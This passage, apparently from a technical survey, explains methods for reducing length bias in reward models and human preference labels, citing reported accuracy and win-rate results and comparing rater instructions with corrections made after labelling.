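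In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to separating length from quality, because length is part of quality when a user asks for a certain length. They teach the reward model about length explicitly by keeping the response fixed and changing the prompt. For example, a 150-word explanation of photosynthesis should score higher for "Explain photosynthesis" than for "Explain photosynthesis in 100 words or less". A program can generate these comparisons without new human labels, and the reward model trains on them alongside the ordinary ones.

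This method raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B from 55.6% to 72.4% on test pairs rewritten so that length no longer revealed the answer. In a separate test, a language model trained against one of these reward models wrote responses less than half as long as those of a model trained against an ordinary reward model. A model rater judged them better than the starting model's responses 49.3% of the time, compared with 40.3% with the ordinary reward model. So the method avoided much of the damage that ordinary training had done, but it doesn't seem to have improved on the starting model.

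| Method | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to raters | Raters can understand it and act on it | A trial with human raters |
| Length-matched pairs | Rewriting can change length and keep the meaning | Extra responses and checks on the rewriting |
| Length-controlled win rate | A formula can separate length from quality | Almost none, but the training labels stay biased |
| Response-conditioned reward model | Learning explicit length limits weakens the general preference for length | Extra training, but no new labels |

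### Changing the judgement or correcting it later

Only an instruction can change the rater's judgement. Suppose a rater chooses the longer of two answers because it looks thorough, and doesn't notice a mistake in it. A later correction can lower the scores of long answers in general, but it can't show that this one contains a mistake. An instruction that asks the rater to check the content might lead them to find it.

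Developers can check and reverse a correction made after labels are collected. They still have the original labels, so they can try several strengths of correction and drop it if it does harm. The correction in *One Bias After Another* removes the part of a reward model's activations that tracks length. It lowered average accuracy on a benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and switching it off restores the original scores. By contrast, once raters have judged a pair under a new instruction, nobody knows what they would have chosen under the old one.

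Developers can both change the instruction and apply a correction for length bias, but they need to estimate the correction from labels that raters gave under the new instruction. If the new instruction has already made raters neutral, a correction based on the old labels would subtract the length bias a second time and leave the reward model biased against long responses. To keep comparing the two instructions, developers could have separate raters judge a random tenth of the pairs under the old one.
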